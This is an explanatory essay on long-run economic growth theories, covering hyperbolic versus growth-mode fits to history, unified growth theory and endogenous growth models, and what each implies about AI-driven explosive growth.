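Other data sets offer little independent confirmation. Kremer, Roodman and De Long, whose series Hanson used, all relied on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose income estimates Roodman used, also relied on it for much of his work on the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

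Roodman tested whether errors in the early figures would change his result. Dividing the earliest ones by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved the median explosion year only from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying them instead moved it to 2043. Both tests shift all the early figures in the same direction, so they don't show how one bad figure in the middle of the series would affect the result.

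The evidence for continuous acceleration could depend mostly on the population estimate for AD 1. Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same rate would imply hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is far more plausible. (In Kremer's table, it grew about fortyfold.) Christiano therefore accepted that the evidence for acceleration between farming and industry was weak.

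Much of the case for continuous acceleration then depends on the Industrial Revolution. When Garfinkel fitted population data only up to 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. That includes zero, which means no acceleration, and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change over a few centuries explains the modern speed-up at least as well as a long-standing trend. He also doubts that invention drove most growth in farming societies. People cleared land, acquired draft animals and spread existing crops, and none of that requires the loop in Kremer's model.

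Christiano replied that the data are best for the centuries since 1500, and that three exponentials fit the acceleration in those centuries terribly. Garfinkel saw no reason why a transition between two kinds of economy should follow a sum of exponentials. He added that maize and potatoes from the Americas had boosted population at the start of the period, which was luck and had little to do with any trend.

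They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between industrial and farming societies, including energy sources, transport, education, institutions and organised research. Christiano thought the length of the list was a problem, because the combined effect of so many changes would be gradual unless they all happened together. Garfinkel answered that historians do think they happened within the same few centuries, and that some caused others. He had no complete explanation, and considered both accounts about equally plausible.

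The record since 1960 is harder to reconcile with a hyperbola. Roodman checked where each observation fell within the range his model implied for it. The observations climbed steadily towards the top of the range from 1820 to 1913, and sank with every decade from 1960. Such long runs should be rare if the shocks were random. Christiano counts the slowdown as evidence against continuous acceleration and thinks it raises the odds of stagnation. Judging by the whole of history, though, he still considers renewed acceleration the most likely single outcome.

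Researchers disagree about whether the dispute matters for forecasts. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbola suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that abandoning the hyperbola would only somewhat weaken his case for explosive growth this century. He reasons that a sequence of growth modes also allows for a dramatic speed-up, and that the theoretical reasons for expecting one don't depend on ancient population figures. He admits that there is no strong reason for future modes to follow a regular pattern. Christiano concludes from history only that acceleration may or may not come soon, but he thinks this is still a large change for anyone who assumed that the future would resemble the recent past.

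### Telling the two apart

The two descriptions differ most in what should happen before a takeoff. Without shocks, a hyperbola with Roodman's B that reaches infinity in 2047 implies these growth rates:

| Year | Hyperbola ending in 2047 | Sequence of modes |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9% | The industrial rate, 5–6% in Hanson's fits |
| 2030 | 12% | Little change, unless a new mode has begun |
| 2040 | 32% | Little change, unless a new mode has begun |
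| 2045 | 250% | Little change, unless a new mode has begun |

World output is growing at about 3.5%, so both figures are too high for 2026, and the hyperbola's is further off. Some of the hyperbola's error comes from assuming that output has followed the curve since 2019. If output has instead grown by 3% a year since then, restarting the curve from the present level of output gives growth of nearly 8% and a singularity in about 2051. Even a singularity in 2063, two standard errors after Roodman's median, would imply growth of about 5% now.

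Growth over the coming decades could therefore help distinguish the two views. If growth climbed from 3.5% to 5% and then 8% over a generation, a hyperbola with a later singularity date would fit. If it instead stayed around 3% for several more decades and then jumped within a few years, that would favour growth modes, especially if it then settled at a new constant rate, because hyperbolic growth keeps accelerating until some physical limit intervenes. If growth is still 3% in 2100, Roodman's curve will have failed, but someone who believes in modes could still say that the industrial mode was a long one.

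A sudden jump in world output could come from a small sector that had grown smoothly for years before it noticeably affected the total. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two and adds about five percentage points to growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy. To tell whether growth had accelerated continuously, researchers would need to look at output by sector and region as well as the world total.

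Better evidence about the past could help sooner. If growth followed a hyperbola, its rate should have risen during the farming era as population grew, whereas in Hanson's scheme the rate should have been roughly constant between transitions. Researchers can estimate ancient populations without the 1978 atlas by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Garfinkel, who found the regional bursts of growth in such data, thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the data are useless for this question. Christiano trusts the data less, because people who change their way of life also change what they leave behind. He thinks only the long series for China's population could be strong evidence on its own, and that it is compatible with continuous acceleration, given a reasonable allowance for noise.

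## What does unified growth theory say about the last great acceleration?

Hanson's exponentials and Roodman's hyperbola describe how growth sped up, while unified growth theorists try to derive the speed-up from the decisions of families and firms. The leading one is Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University and author of *Unified Growth Theory* (2011). His earlier survey, *From Stagnation to Growth* (2004), argues that other growth models are inconsistent with the main features of long-run growth. A unified theory has to produce thousands of years of stagnation, the Industrial Revolution and modern growth from one set of equations that stays the same throughout.

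The stagnant period is a Malthusian economy, in which population growth absorbs the gains from better technology and leaves income per person unchanged. England roughly fits this description. Real wages there were about the same in 1800 as in 1300, according to studies collected in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997). *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998) shows the exception after the Black Death, from 1410 to 1510, when the population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50% above their normal level.

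Western Europe left this state gradually. Galor and Weil report that total output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% from 1700 to 1820, and that population growth took up two thirds of the increase in both periods. Its share then fell to 40% between 1820 and 1870 and to 20% between 1929 and 1990. The fall reflects the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Richer Europeans had more children for decades, then began to have fewer. In England, yearly births per 1,000 women of childbearing age dropped from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

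### Galor and Weil's model

Galor and Weil's paper, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2000, starts with a production function for land and labour:

Y = H^α × (A × X)^(1−α)

H is labour weighted by skill, X is the fixed supply of land, and A is technology. Because A multiplies land, doubling A has the same effect as doubling the land. In the Malthusian state, the population eventually doubles too.

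Technology grows at a rate g(e, L), which rises with the population L and with the education e of current workers. Even a population with no schooling makes some progress, and a larger one makes more, as in Kremer's loop.

Progress in turn raises the value of schooling. A child's skill, h(e, g), rises with education, e, and falls with the pace of change, g. The idea comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if farming methods stay the same for generations. But when methods change quickly, much of what the parents know goes out of date, and schooling limits the loss by helping children analyse what is new.

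Parents care about their own consumption, c, and about the total income of their children:

u = c^(1−γ) × (w × n × h)^γ

Here n is the number of children, w is the future wage for a unit of skilled labour, and γ is the weight that parents put on their children's income. Each child takes a fraction τ of a parent's time, plus κ for each unit of education. Parents add education as long as it raises the child's skill by a larger percentage than it raises the child's cost. At the best choice the two are equal:

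(change in h from one more unit of e) / h = κ / (τ + κe)

When technology changes slowly, even the first unit of schooling isn't worth what parents would give up for it, so they provide none. Above some threshold rate of progress they begin to educate their children, and they provide more schooling as progress speeds up. The threshold doesn't depend on the parents' income. In this model, people choose fewer, better-educated children because technology is changing faster, whereas many other theories of the demographic transition hold that they do so because they have become rich.

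Very poor parents have to work most of the time to reach subsistence, so each rise in wages frees some time for children. Once parents are comfortably above subsistence, they spend a fixed share of their time, γ, on children, however rich they become. In the following example, subsistence is 70, γ is 30%, an unschooled child takes 12.5% of a parent's time, and each year of schooling takes another 2.5%. Each child in the model has one parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant.

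| Income if the parent worked full time | Schooling per child | Parent's time spent on children | Children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | none | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| 90 | none | 22% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 year | 30% | 2.0 |
| 200 | 4 years | 30% | 1.3 |
| 400 | 7 years | 30% | 1.0 |

Population growth rises and then falls, as it did in Europe. Income per person depends on how fast technology grows relative to population. The technology and land available to each worker change by a factor of (1 + g)/n per generation, where g is the growth rate of technology and n is the factor by which population grows. In the Malthusian state 1 + g equals n, but in the modern state technology grows faster than population and incomes keep rising.

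### Why the change looks sudden

In unified growth theory, population and technology grow slowly for thousands of years without changing how people live, until technological progress is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Educated children then speed up that progress, which makes education more valuable for their own children.

Galor and Weil leave their functions general, but a numerical example shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose technology grows by b + 0.15e per cent a year, where e is years of schooling and b is proportional to population. Parents buy no schooling if growth, g, is 0.5% or less, and 12 × (1 − 0.5/g) years if it is higher. As population growth slowly raises b from 0.1 to 0.5, technology growth rises by only 0.4 percentage points. If the population then increases by another 2%, b reaches 0.51, and even if it stays there the following happens:

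| Generation | Technology growth per year | Schooling given to the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51% | 0.2 years |
| 2 | 0.55% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.66% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.95% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1.36% | 7.6 |
| 6 | 1.65% | 8.4 |
| Eventually | 1.81% | 8.7 |

A 2% larger population more than triples the growth rate, but most of the rise takes three generations. An observer in the first generation would see almost nothing unusual in the growth figures.

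The example also shows that the date of the takeoff need not be fixed. When b is 0.4, an economy without schooling stays at 0.4% growth indefinitely, but one that already had 8.4 years of schooling would keep growing at about 1.7%. Galor and Weil's model has the same pair of stable outcomes at intermediate population sizes. They note that a large enough shock could move an economy from one outcome to the other, but they don't explore this possibility.

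The model therefore combines elements of the two accounts of history in the previous sections. Before the threshold, growth accelerates slowly with population, as on a hyperbola. At the threshold, a new feedback loop starts, and growth rises to a much higher rate within a few generations. Roodman's equation has no such threshold, but he calls Galor and Weil's theory perhaps the most comprehensive of the theories meant to reproduce the Industrial Revolution.

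### A technology waiting to become profitable

Hansen and Prescott's model, published in its final form in 2002, has no role for schooling. An economy can make its one product in two ways. Farms use capital, labour and land, while factories need only capital and labour:

Farms: Y = A_F × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × X^0.3

Factories: Y = A_S × K^0.4 × N^0.6

K is capital, N is the number of workers and X is land. Productivity improves in both sectors, but much faster in factories. Hansen and Prescott set the rates at 3.2% and 51.8% per 35-year period, or about 0.09% and 1.2% a year.

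At first factories are so unproductive that nobody builds one. They become profitable when

A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

where r is the rent on capital and w is the wage. The right-hand side is what the capital and labour for one unit of output would cost if A_S were 1. In a Malthusian economy it stays constant, because population growth holds wages down. A_S keeps rising, so it must eventually pass that level. In their simulation, farming's share of capital and labour then falls below 1% within three generations, or about a century.

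Land becomes less important during the transition. Hansen and Prescott compare this with the fall in the value of American farmland, from 88% of a year's national output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

This model is the closest thing in the literature to a theoretical basis for Hanson's growth modes. Each production method has its own constant growth rate, and the economy switches when the faster-growing one becomes competitive. The model also explains why the new mode doesn't start earlier, which Hanson's curves did not.

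But Hansen and Prescott assume the growth rates instead of explaining them. At 1.2% a year, factory productivity in AD 1 would have been about one two-billionth of its level in 1800, and it would have improved steadily for eighteen centuries before anyone operated a factory. They also take the rise and fall of population growth from historical data, and say that their theory does not explain why population growth eventually fell.

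### Was the Industrial Revolution inevitable?

Charles Jones, whose view of past inventions opened the discussion of levels and rates, put numbers on the loop between people and ideas. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulates the world economy from 25,000 BC. Research adds new ideas in each period according to

new ideas = δ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

where A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of people looking for new ones, and δ is a constant. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find faster as the stock grows, and a λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Jones sets β at 0.5 and λ at 0.75.

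More people bring more ideas but also leave less land for each person. In the long run, each 1% of population growth raises technology by λ/β per cent, here 1.5%, while crowding on the land lowers output per person by a third of a per cent. With these values, the gain from ideas is much larger than the loss from crowding. If β were above 2.25, the loss would be larger and the economy would never escape stagnation, although technology and population would keep growing.

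Under steady conditions, the simulation produces thousands of years of slow growth followed by an industrial revolution at about the right time, but its population is too high. To match the population record exactly, Jones lets both productivity and the share of output that goes to inventors vary. Productivity can fall in times of war or plague, and he interprets the inventors' share as a measure of property rights and other institutions that reward invention.

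In Jones's simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as in the earliest period. Jones divides the increase into a factor of 108 from the larger population, a factor of 4 from earlier discoveries that make new ones easier, and a factor of 245 from better rewards for inventors. When he reruns the simulation with rewards held at their nineteenth-century level, the takeoff comes more than 300 years later. He concludes that an industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the parameter values he considers, but that its date was not.

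The factor of 245 is hard to take at face value because Jones has no historical data on rewards to inventors. He assumes a share of 5% of output for the twentieth century and works out the earlier shares from population growth. When population grew too slowly, his method sets the share to zero. His tables therefore show no new ideas between 500 BC and AD 600, and none in the seventeenth century, even though Newton published his laws of motion then. In the working paper's abstract, Jones calls rewards to inventors the single most important factor in the transition. In the published abstract of *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), he adds the word "arguably".

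### Objections to the theory

Schooling in Britain spread mostly after industrialisation had begun. Galor and Weil's own figures give an average of 2.3 years of schooling for people born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805, when the new cotton machinery and steam engines were already decades old. The average reached 5.2 years for those born in the 1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900. The economic historian David Mitch has argued that formal education contributed little to Britain's early industrialisation. Other explanations don't depend on schools. Robert Allen points to high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing in Britain, and Joel Mokyr points to the growth of practical and scientific knowledge.

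Galor and Weil accept that parts of the Industrial Revolution reduced the need for skill in the long run, but argue that the arrival of any new technology still favours people who can adapt. They cite a study of India's green revolution, in which new crop varieties raised both the return to schooling and enrolment. Galor's later work gives education only a limited role in the first phase of industrialisation and a larger one afterwards. The revised theory can explain why growth continued and birth rates fell, but not why the acceleration began.

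Population size also can't explain why the acceleration began in Britain, which had about 8 million of the world's 610 million people in 1700. Galor and Weil suggest that culture and policy could change the timing from country to country, and Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policies put England ahead of China. These additions are plausible, but they don't follow from either model.

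A model built to reproduce one event whose outcome was already known is also difficult to test. All three models produce stagnation followed by growth, but they treat the fall in birth rates differently. In Galor and Weil's model, parents have fewer children in response to faster technological change. In Jones's, higher wages mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children. Hansen and Prescott offer no cause. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, tries to distinguish the explanations by their other implications. Galor and Weil say that their model doesn't fully apply to countries industrialising today, because those countries can import technology and medicine, which limits their use as further tests.

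Jones's forecasts offer a partial test of his model, though he warns against taking them seriously. In his simulation, world population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years after the actual peak, and population levels off at over 25 billion around 2100.

Ron Nielsen, of Griffith University in Australia, rejects the idea of separate regimes. In a series of papers from 2016 onwards, he argues that Angus Maddison's historical data show unbroken hyperbolic growth in both output and population, with no Malthusian stagnation and no takeoff. Income per person would then be the ratio of two hyperbolas, which can look flat for centuries and then steep. For example, if the population curve reached infinity in 2030 and the output curve in 1980, income per person would rise by 8% between AD 1 and 1500, by 47% between 1500 and 1900, and by 64% between 1900 and 1950. Most of his papers appeared in little-known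 journals, and growth economists have largely ignored them.

Nielsen is right that a flat line followed by a steep one doesn't prove there was a break in the growth process. But the estimates before 1500 are also too few and too uncertain to show that growth was hyperbolic. A smoothly accelerating population is also compatible with Galor and Weil's model, which includes the same feedback, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. The demographic transition is harder to reconcile with Nielsen's view, because good modern records show birth rates falling as incomes rise, which is a change in how growth works.

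### What carries over to AI

Taken literally, Galor and Weil's model treats the Industrial Revolution as a one-time event and gives no reason to expect another acceleration. Average schooling can rise from almost nothing to nine years only once. Parents have already switched to smaller families, and if population falls in the modern growth regime, education and technological progress slow down too.

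Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, draws the opposite conclusion in the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. He argues that the demographic transition broke the feedback loop between people and ideas, because richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. AI systems that could replace human workers across a broad range of tasks would restore the loop, because their owners could spend extra output on computers to run more of them. This argument does not depend on the theory's claims about schooling.

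The disagreement is about where AI belongs in the equations. If AI is another invention like electricity, it raises A. People become richer but don't have more children, so the loop stays broken. If AI can do the work of researchers, it adds to L, which would then no longer depend on births. The trade-off that slowed population growth would also be much weaker for AI, because a developer can train a system once and run many copies, whereas parents pay to educate each child.

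Even a restored loop need not bring a sudden change. Hansen and Prescott's model is more relevant to whether the change would be sudden, because AI labour, like the robots in Hanson's model, could stay unused until it becomes cheaper than the alternative. Suppose a machine that can do a certain job costs ten times as much as the worker, and its cost halves every two years. For more than six years no firm would buy it, and it would have no effect on output statistics. Once it became cheaper than the worker, every firm would want one.

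Hansen and Prescott's model economy makes only one product, however, so the new technology becomes profitable everywhere at once. In a real economy, AI would become cheaper than people at different times in different jobs, so total output would rise more gradually. The pace would depend on how well the output of automated jobs can substitute for the output of the rest.

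## What do theories of innovation imply if AI can supply the labour?

Endogenous growth theory treats technology as something an economy produces, using researchers and existing knowledge as inputs. The theory owes much to a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer. Davidson credits Romer with the insight that ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use them at once, like the recipe shared by the two bakeries. Non-rivalry is the source of the increasing returns described earlier.

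In Romer's model, technology A grows by a percentage proportional to the number of researchers, L:

dA/dt = δ × A × L

A constant number of researchers gives constant growth for ever, and twice as many researchers give twice the growth.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the second prediction had failed. The number of researchers in rich countries had grown enormously while growth had stayed about the same. Under Romer's formula, an eightfold increase in researchers would turn 2% growth into 16%. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, quotes Jones's description of Romer's assumption as "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns". Jones used a more general formula, which also underlies his simulation of the Industrial Revolution:

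dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

When β is 0 and λ is 1, this is Romer's case. When β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to technology every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. When β is above 1, they add less each year.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, this means that λn equals β times the growth rate of technology, so

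growth of technology = λn/β

With n at 1%, λ at 1 and β at 3, technology grows at 0.33% a year. This rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If a country doubles the share of its people who do research, technology grows faster for a while and then returns to its old rate. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the technology, but lasting growth depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

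### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated the ratio λ/β in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For the US economy as a whole, it was about 0.32, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. At a ratio of one third, the economy needs eight times as many researchers after each doubling of productivity to keep growing at the same rate.

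The ratio varies widely between industries. The efficiency of computer chips doubled about every 18 months for decades, while the workforce that designed them grew only a fifth as quickly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that this implies a ratio of about 5 if chip designers got no help from advances in other industries. They also report work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Correcting for this raises the economy-wide ratio to about 0.6. The correction matters for AI because a developer could copy its most capable system instead of recruiting less capable researchers.

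In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual view that growth has slowed because ideas are getting harder to find. They find that US firms obtain more patents per unit of research spending than before, and that firms with more patent growth still have faster productivity growth. The growth that remains after they account for patents has declined. The problem remains for growth models, in which an "idea" is an improvement in productivity, not a patent. But part of the obstacle may lie outside research, where additional researchers, human or artificial, would do little about it.

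The modern estimate also fits poorly with the long-run models. Jones's simulation used a ratio of 1.5, and his economy escaped stagnation only if the ratio was above one third. At the estimated 0.32, it would have stayed poor forever. Ideas may have become easier or harder to find over the centuries, or research spending today may be a bad measure of the effort that goes into innovation. Either way, a value of β estimated from recent American data may not hold for an economy with a very different research workforce.

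### Building the labour

If machines can do every job, an economy can produce its own workers. In the Cobb-Douglas formula Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), machines then supply both K and L. The exponents add up to 1, so if a fixed share of the machines does each kind of work, output is proportional to A × K, where K now includes the AI systems. Suppose people invest a share s of output in more machines, and machines also do the research:

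Y = A × K

dK/dt = s × A × K

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × K^λ

Capital (K) grows at the rate sA, and technology (A) at the rate K^λ / A^β. The simplest solution is a self-similar path, on which both growth rates rise by the same percentage in any given year, so the ratio between them stays constant.

Because s is constant, capital's growth rate, sA, rises exactly as fast as A does. Call that rate g. Technology's growth rate, K^λ / A^β, rises by λ times the growth of capital minus β times the growth of technology, which is λsA − βg. Setting the two equal gives

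g = λsA − βg

and therefore

g = λsA / (1+β)

Technology's growth rate is proportional to its level, so technology follows a hyperbola. This is true for any positive λ, however large β is, so ideas being harder to find delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. An economy that starts away from this path moves towards it. If technology is growing too fast relative to capital, new machines can't make up for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and its growth slows.

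On the path, the formula diverges after a time equal to (1+β)/λ divided by capital's initial growth rate. With λ = 1 and β = 3, this takes 40 years (4/0.10) if capital first grows at 10% a year, and about 13 years if it first grows at 30%. The table follows the slower case and gives instantaneous growth rates.

| Years from the start | Growth of capital | Growth of technology | Growth of output | Output, starting from 1 |
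|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 13% | 3.3% | 17% | 4.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 32 |
| 30 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1,024 |
| 35 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 32,768 |

Growth passes Davidson's threshold of 30% a year after a little over two decades. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 15%, a gentler acceleration than in Roodman's fit to the historical data, where each doubling raised it by almost half. The growth rates in the table are high largely because they start at 12.5%, which is already far outside historical experience for the world economy.

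The date also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just on the ratio that Bloom and his colleagues estimated. Trammell and Korinek point out that we can't tell from the data whether both are high or both are low. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, the ratio is still one third, but the formula diverges after 50 years instead of 40. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, it diverges after 130 years.

### What the derivation leaves out

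The equations omit depreciation. If machines wear out faster than the economy can replace them, the stock of machines shrinks and the feedback may never begin. Once technology has advanced far enough for machines to multiply quickly, depreciation makes little difference.

Production also needs land and other natural resources, which investment can't increase. Doubling the number of machines therefore less than doubles output, which economists can represent by raising K to a power below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is still hyperbolic if this power and the ratio λ/β add up to more than 1. With a ratio of 0.32, the power has to exceed 0.68.

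The same condition helps explain why growth has not exploded yet. While production needs human workers, the power on capital is only about one third. Adding 0.32 gives about 0.65, well short of 1, even if money could buy unlimited research. If machines replaced the workers, natural resources would be the main input left in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek report that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, which suggests that the power on capital would rise to about 0.95.

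That share could rise as resources become scarce relative to machines. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources may eventually limit growth, but expect a substantial period of acceleration first. People currently use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface.

The equation Y = A × K also assumes that no task still requires a person. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that weak links, the slow tasks on which others depend, would restrain explosive growth. The derivation does not show how many such tasks there will be.

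### Three ways to use the result

Davidson uses the theory to connect the long-run growth record to the modern one. Like Besiroglu, he argues that the demographic transition broke the feedback loop between people and ideas, and that AI able to replace workers and researchers would restore it. He gives the semi-endogenous explanation of modern growth a probability of about 75%.

Davidson therefore finds both stagnation and explosive growth plausible. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so without AI that can supply research labour, the number of researchers should grow more slowly and income growth should decline. With such AI, growth could explode. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gives explosive growth this century a 30% probability, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

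Erdil and Besiroglu themselves identify three drivers of explosive growth, and increasing returns to machines and ideas are only one of them. The number of digital workers could also grow very fast by itself, without any improvement in technology. In their model, investors divide their money between ordinary capital and AI workers. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

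$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output invested. To estimate the cost, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second. The hardware for this costs about $15,000, so an investment share of 20% would be enough. Western countries have historically saved at about that rate, and several East Asian countries have saved much more.

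The result is sensitive to the cost of each AI worker. At $30,000 per worker, the economy would have to invest 32% of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to invest all of it. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers computing but not robot bodies, which many jobs would require. It also leaves out any fall in hardware prices, which would lower the cost. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in building the AI workers would lower growth only slightly.

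The last driver they identify is the temporary surge in growth that rapid automation can produce. For example, if automation raised output fivefold, growth would average 38% a year over five years but only 8% over twenty. After weighing nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they judge that widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

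Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone raises growth, because machines can then build more machines. If technology improves by 1% a year, population is constant, and natural resources earn 5% of income, long-run growth is 1% divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital. That share is about two thirds with human workers, so growth is 1.5% a year, but automating production leaves only the one twentieth that goes to natural resources, which raises growth to 20%.

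Even partial automation of production could raise growth considerably. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build other machines without human labour, but making consumer goods still requires people. If capital has a one-third share in making consumer goods and grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year. This result assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function for consumer goods. With a lower elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, the scarcity of workers would limit consumption growth.

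These three analyses use closely related equations, and each depends crucially on the assumption that capital can replace labour, so they are not three independent confirmations. Their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from that assumption under many versions of growth theory, but it is not evidence that AI will meet the assumption.

### Research without automated production

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if people still do the work of production, output and the capital available for research can't grow without limit unless technology advances quickly enough. With λ/β at one third, automating research raises long-run technology growth only from n/3 to n/2, where n is now the population growth rate. If population grows 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

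Growth could be much faster for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months. Research on that scale might lead to machines that can also automate production, which would make the acceleration last. The returns to software research may also be unusually high, so AI research that improves AI could affect growth differently from research in general.

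Some theories of innovation imply that research has a maximum speed. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, adding researchers can't shorten the sequence, so technology growth approaches a maximum however many machines are used. AI systems might work together better than people do, which would raise that maximum, but nobody knows by how much. Research may also depend on information that comes only from making and using things in the real world. In that case, virtual scientists would run short of it unless the rest of the economy grew as well.

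In other theories, the limit comes from incentives. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a better one replaces it. If AI makes inventions arrive faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, and firms have less reason to invest. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

Automated production would still accelerate growth under these limits. If output equals technology times capital (Y = A × K), capital's growth rate rises in step with technology, even if technology improves by a constant 1% a year. An initial growth rate of 10% would double to 20% in about 70 years. This would not produce a singularity, because the growth rate would itself grow only exponentially.

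### Does growth theory explain steady growth?

The weakest part of endogenous growth theory is its account of past growth. To produce exponential growth, most models need a parameter to have an exact value. In Romer's model, β has to be 0. With a constant number of researchers, growth fades away if β is slightly higher and explodes if it is slightly lower. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models needs an exact condition of this kind. Semi-endogenous models allow a range of values for β, but they need the population to grow exponentially, which the United Nations doesn't expect this century.

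Horii, an economist at the University of Osaka, proposes that measured GDP can grow exponentially even when nothing in the economy does. Statisticians calculate each year's growth by valuing that year's output and the previous year's at the same prices, then compound the yearly rates. Suppose ten new products appear every year, each sells in the same quantity for ever, and each one's price relative to the newest product falls by 2% a year. If a year's sales of a new product are worth 1, total output is worth about 500. The ten new products add 10, so statisticians record growth of 2%. Because the older products have become cheaper by the following year, the total is again worth about 500, and growth is again 2%.

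Horii regards this growth as real, because people value new products that no budget could have bought two centuries ago, such as effective medicines. But in the example, if AI permanently doubled the number of new products introduced each year and prices kept falling at the same rate, measured growth would jump to 4% and then drift back to 2%. Growth would stay higher only if the number of new products introduced each year kept rising or their prices fell faster.

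Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) question whether technology has grown exponentially. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) In *Is Growth Additive?*, they compare a model in which TFP rises by a roughly constant percentage each year with one in which it rises by a roughly constant amount. With US TFP set to 1 in 1947, they find that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5% at first, 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled, and about 1% after sixty.

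They tested the models on US data from 1890 to 2022, using each to forecast TFP ten years ahead. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight, but by the end almost all of the weight had moved to the additive model, whose typical forecast error was about a third smaller. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they studied. In South Korea and Taiwan, TFP rose in nearly straight lines even during their "miracle" years. The result for China was ambiguous.

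The test compares a straight line with an exponential curve, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reject curves that bend upwards less than an exponential. Semi-endogenous theory can produce such a curve if growth in the number of researchers slows. Jones and colleagues also say that their finding doesn't settle how research produces ideas. They suggest that β is close to 1 for the economy as a whole, but that would give constant yearly gains only if research effort were constant. If effort has grown, constant gains imply either a β above 1 or a λ near zero.

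The line for US TFP also became much steeper around 1930. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2022), finds two earlier increases in slope, in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the straight line for the twentieth century but objects that Philippon doesn't explain when such breaks occur or how large they are. Philippon suggests that they arrive at random, with a chance of 0.5% to 1% a year. If so, they shouldn't become more frequent over time, but the long-run acceleration of growth seems to require that they do. People who expect AI to transform the economy could describe it as the next break, but the additive model gives no way to judge whether they are right.

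Roodman draws a different lesson from theorists' trouble with steady growth. He thinks the steadiness is what needs explaining. Davidson was surprised by how hard it was to find a good reason for exponential growth, and became more willing to see the modern period as a transition, either to slower growth or back to acceleration.

One possible explanation for steady growth comes from a model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which market forces keep the growth rate constant. Research has increasing returns, but higher profits attract new firms, which divides the research effort among more firms. Davidson finds the idea useful but doubts the details, because the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population and implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

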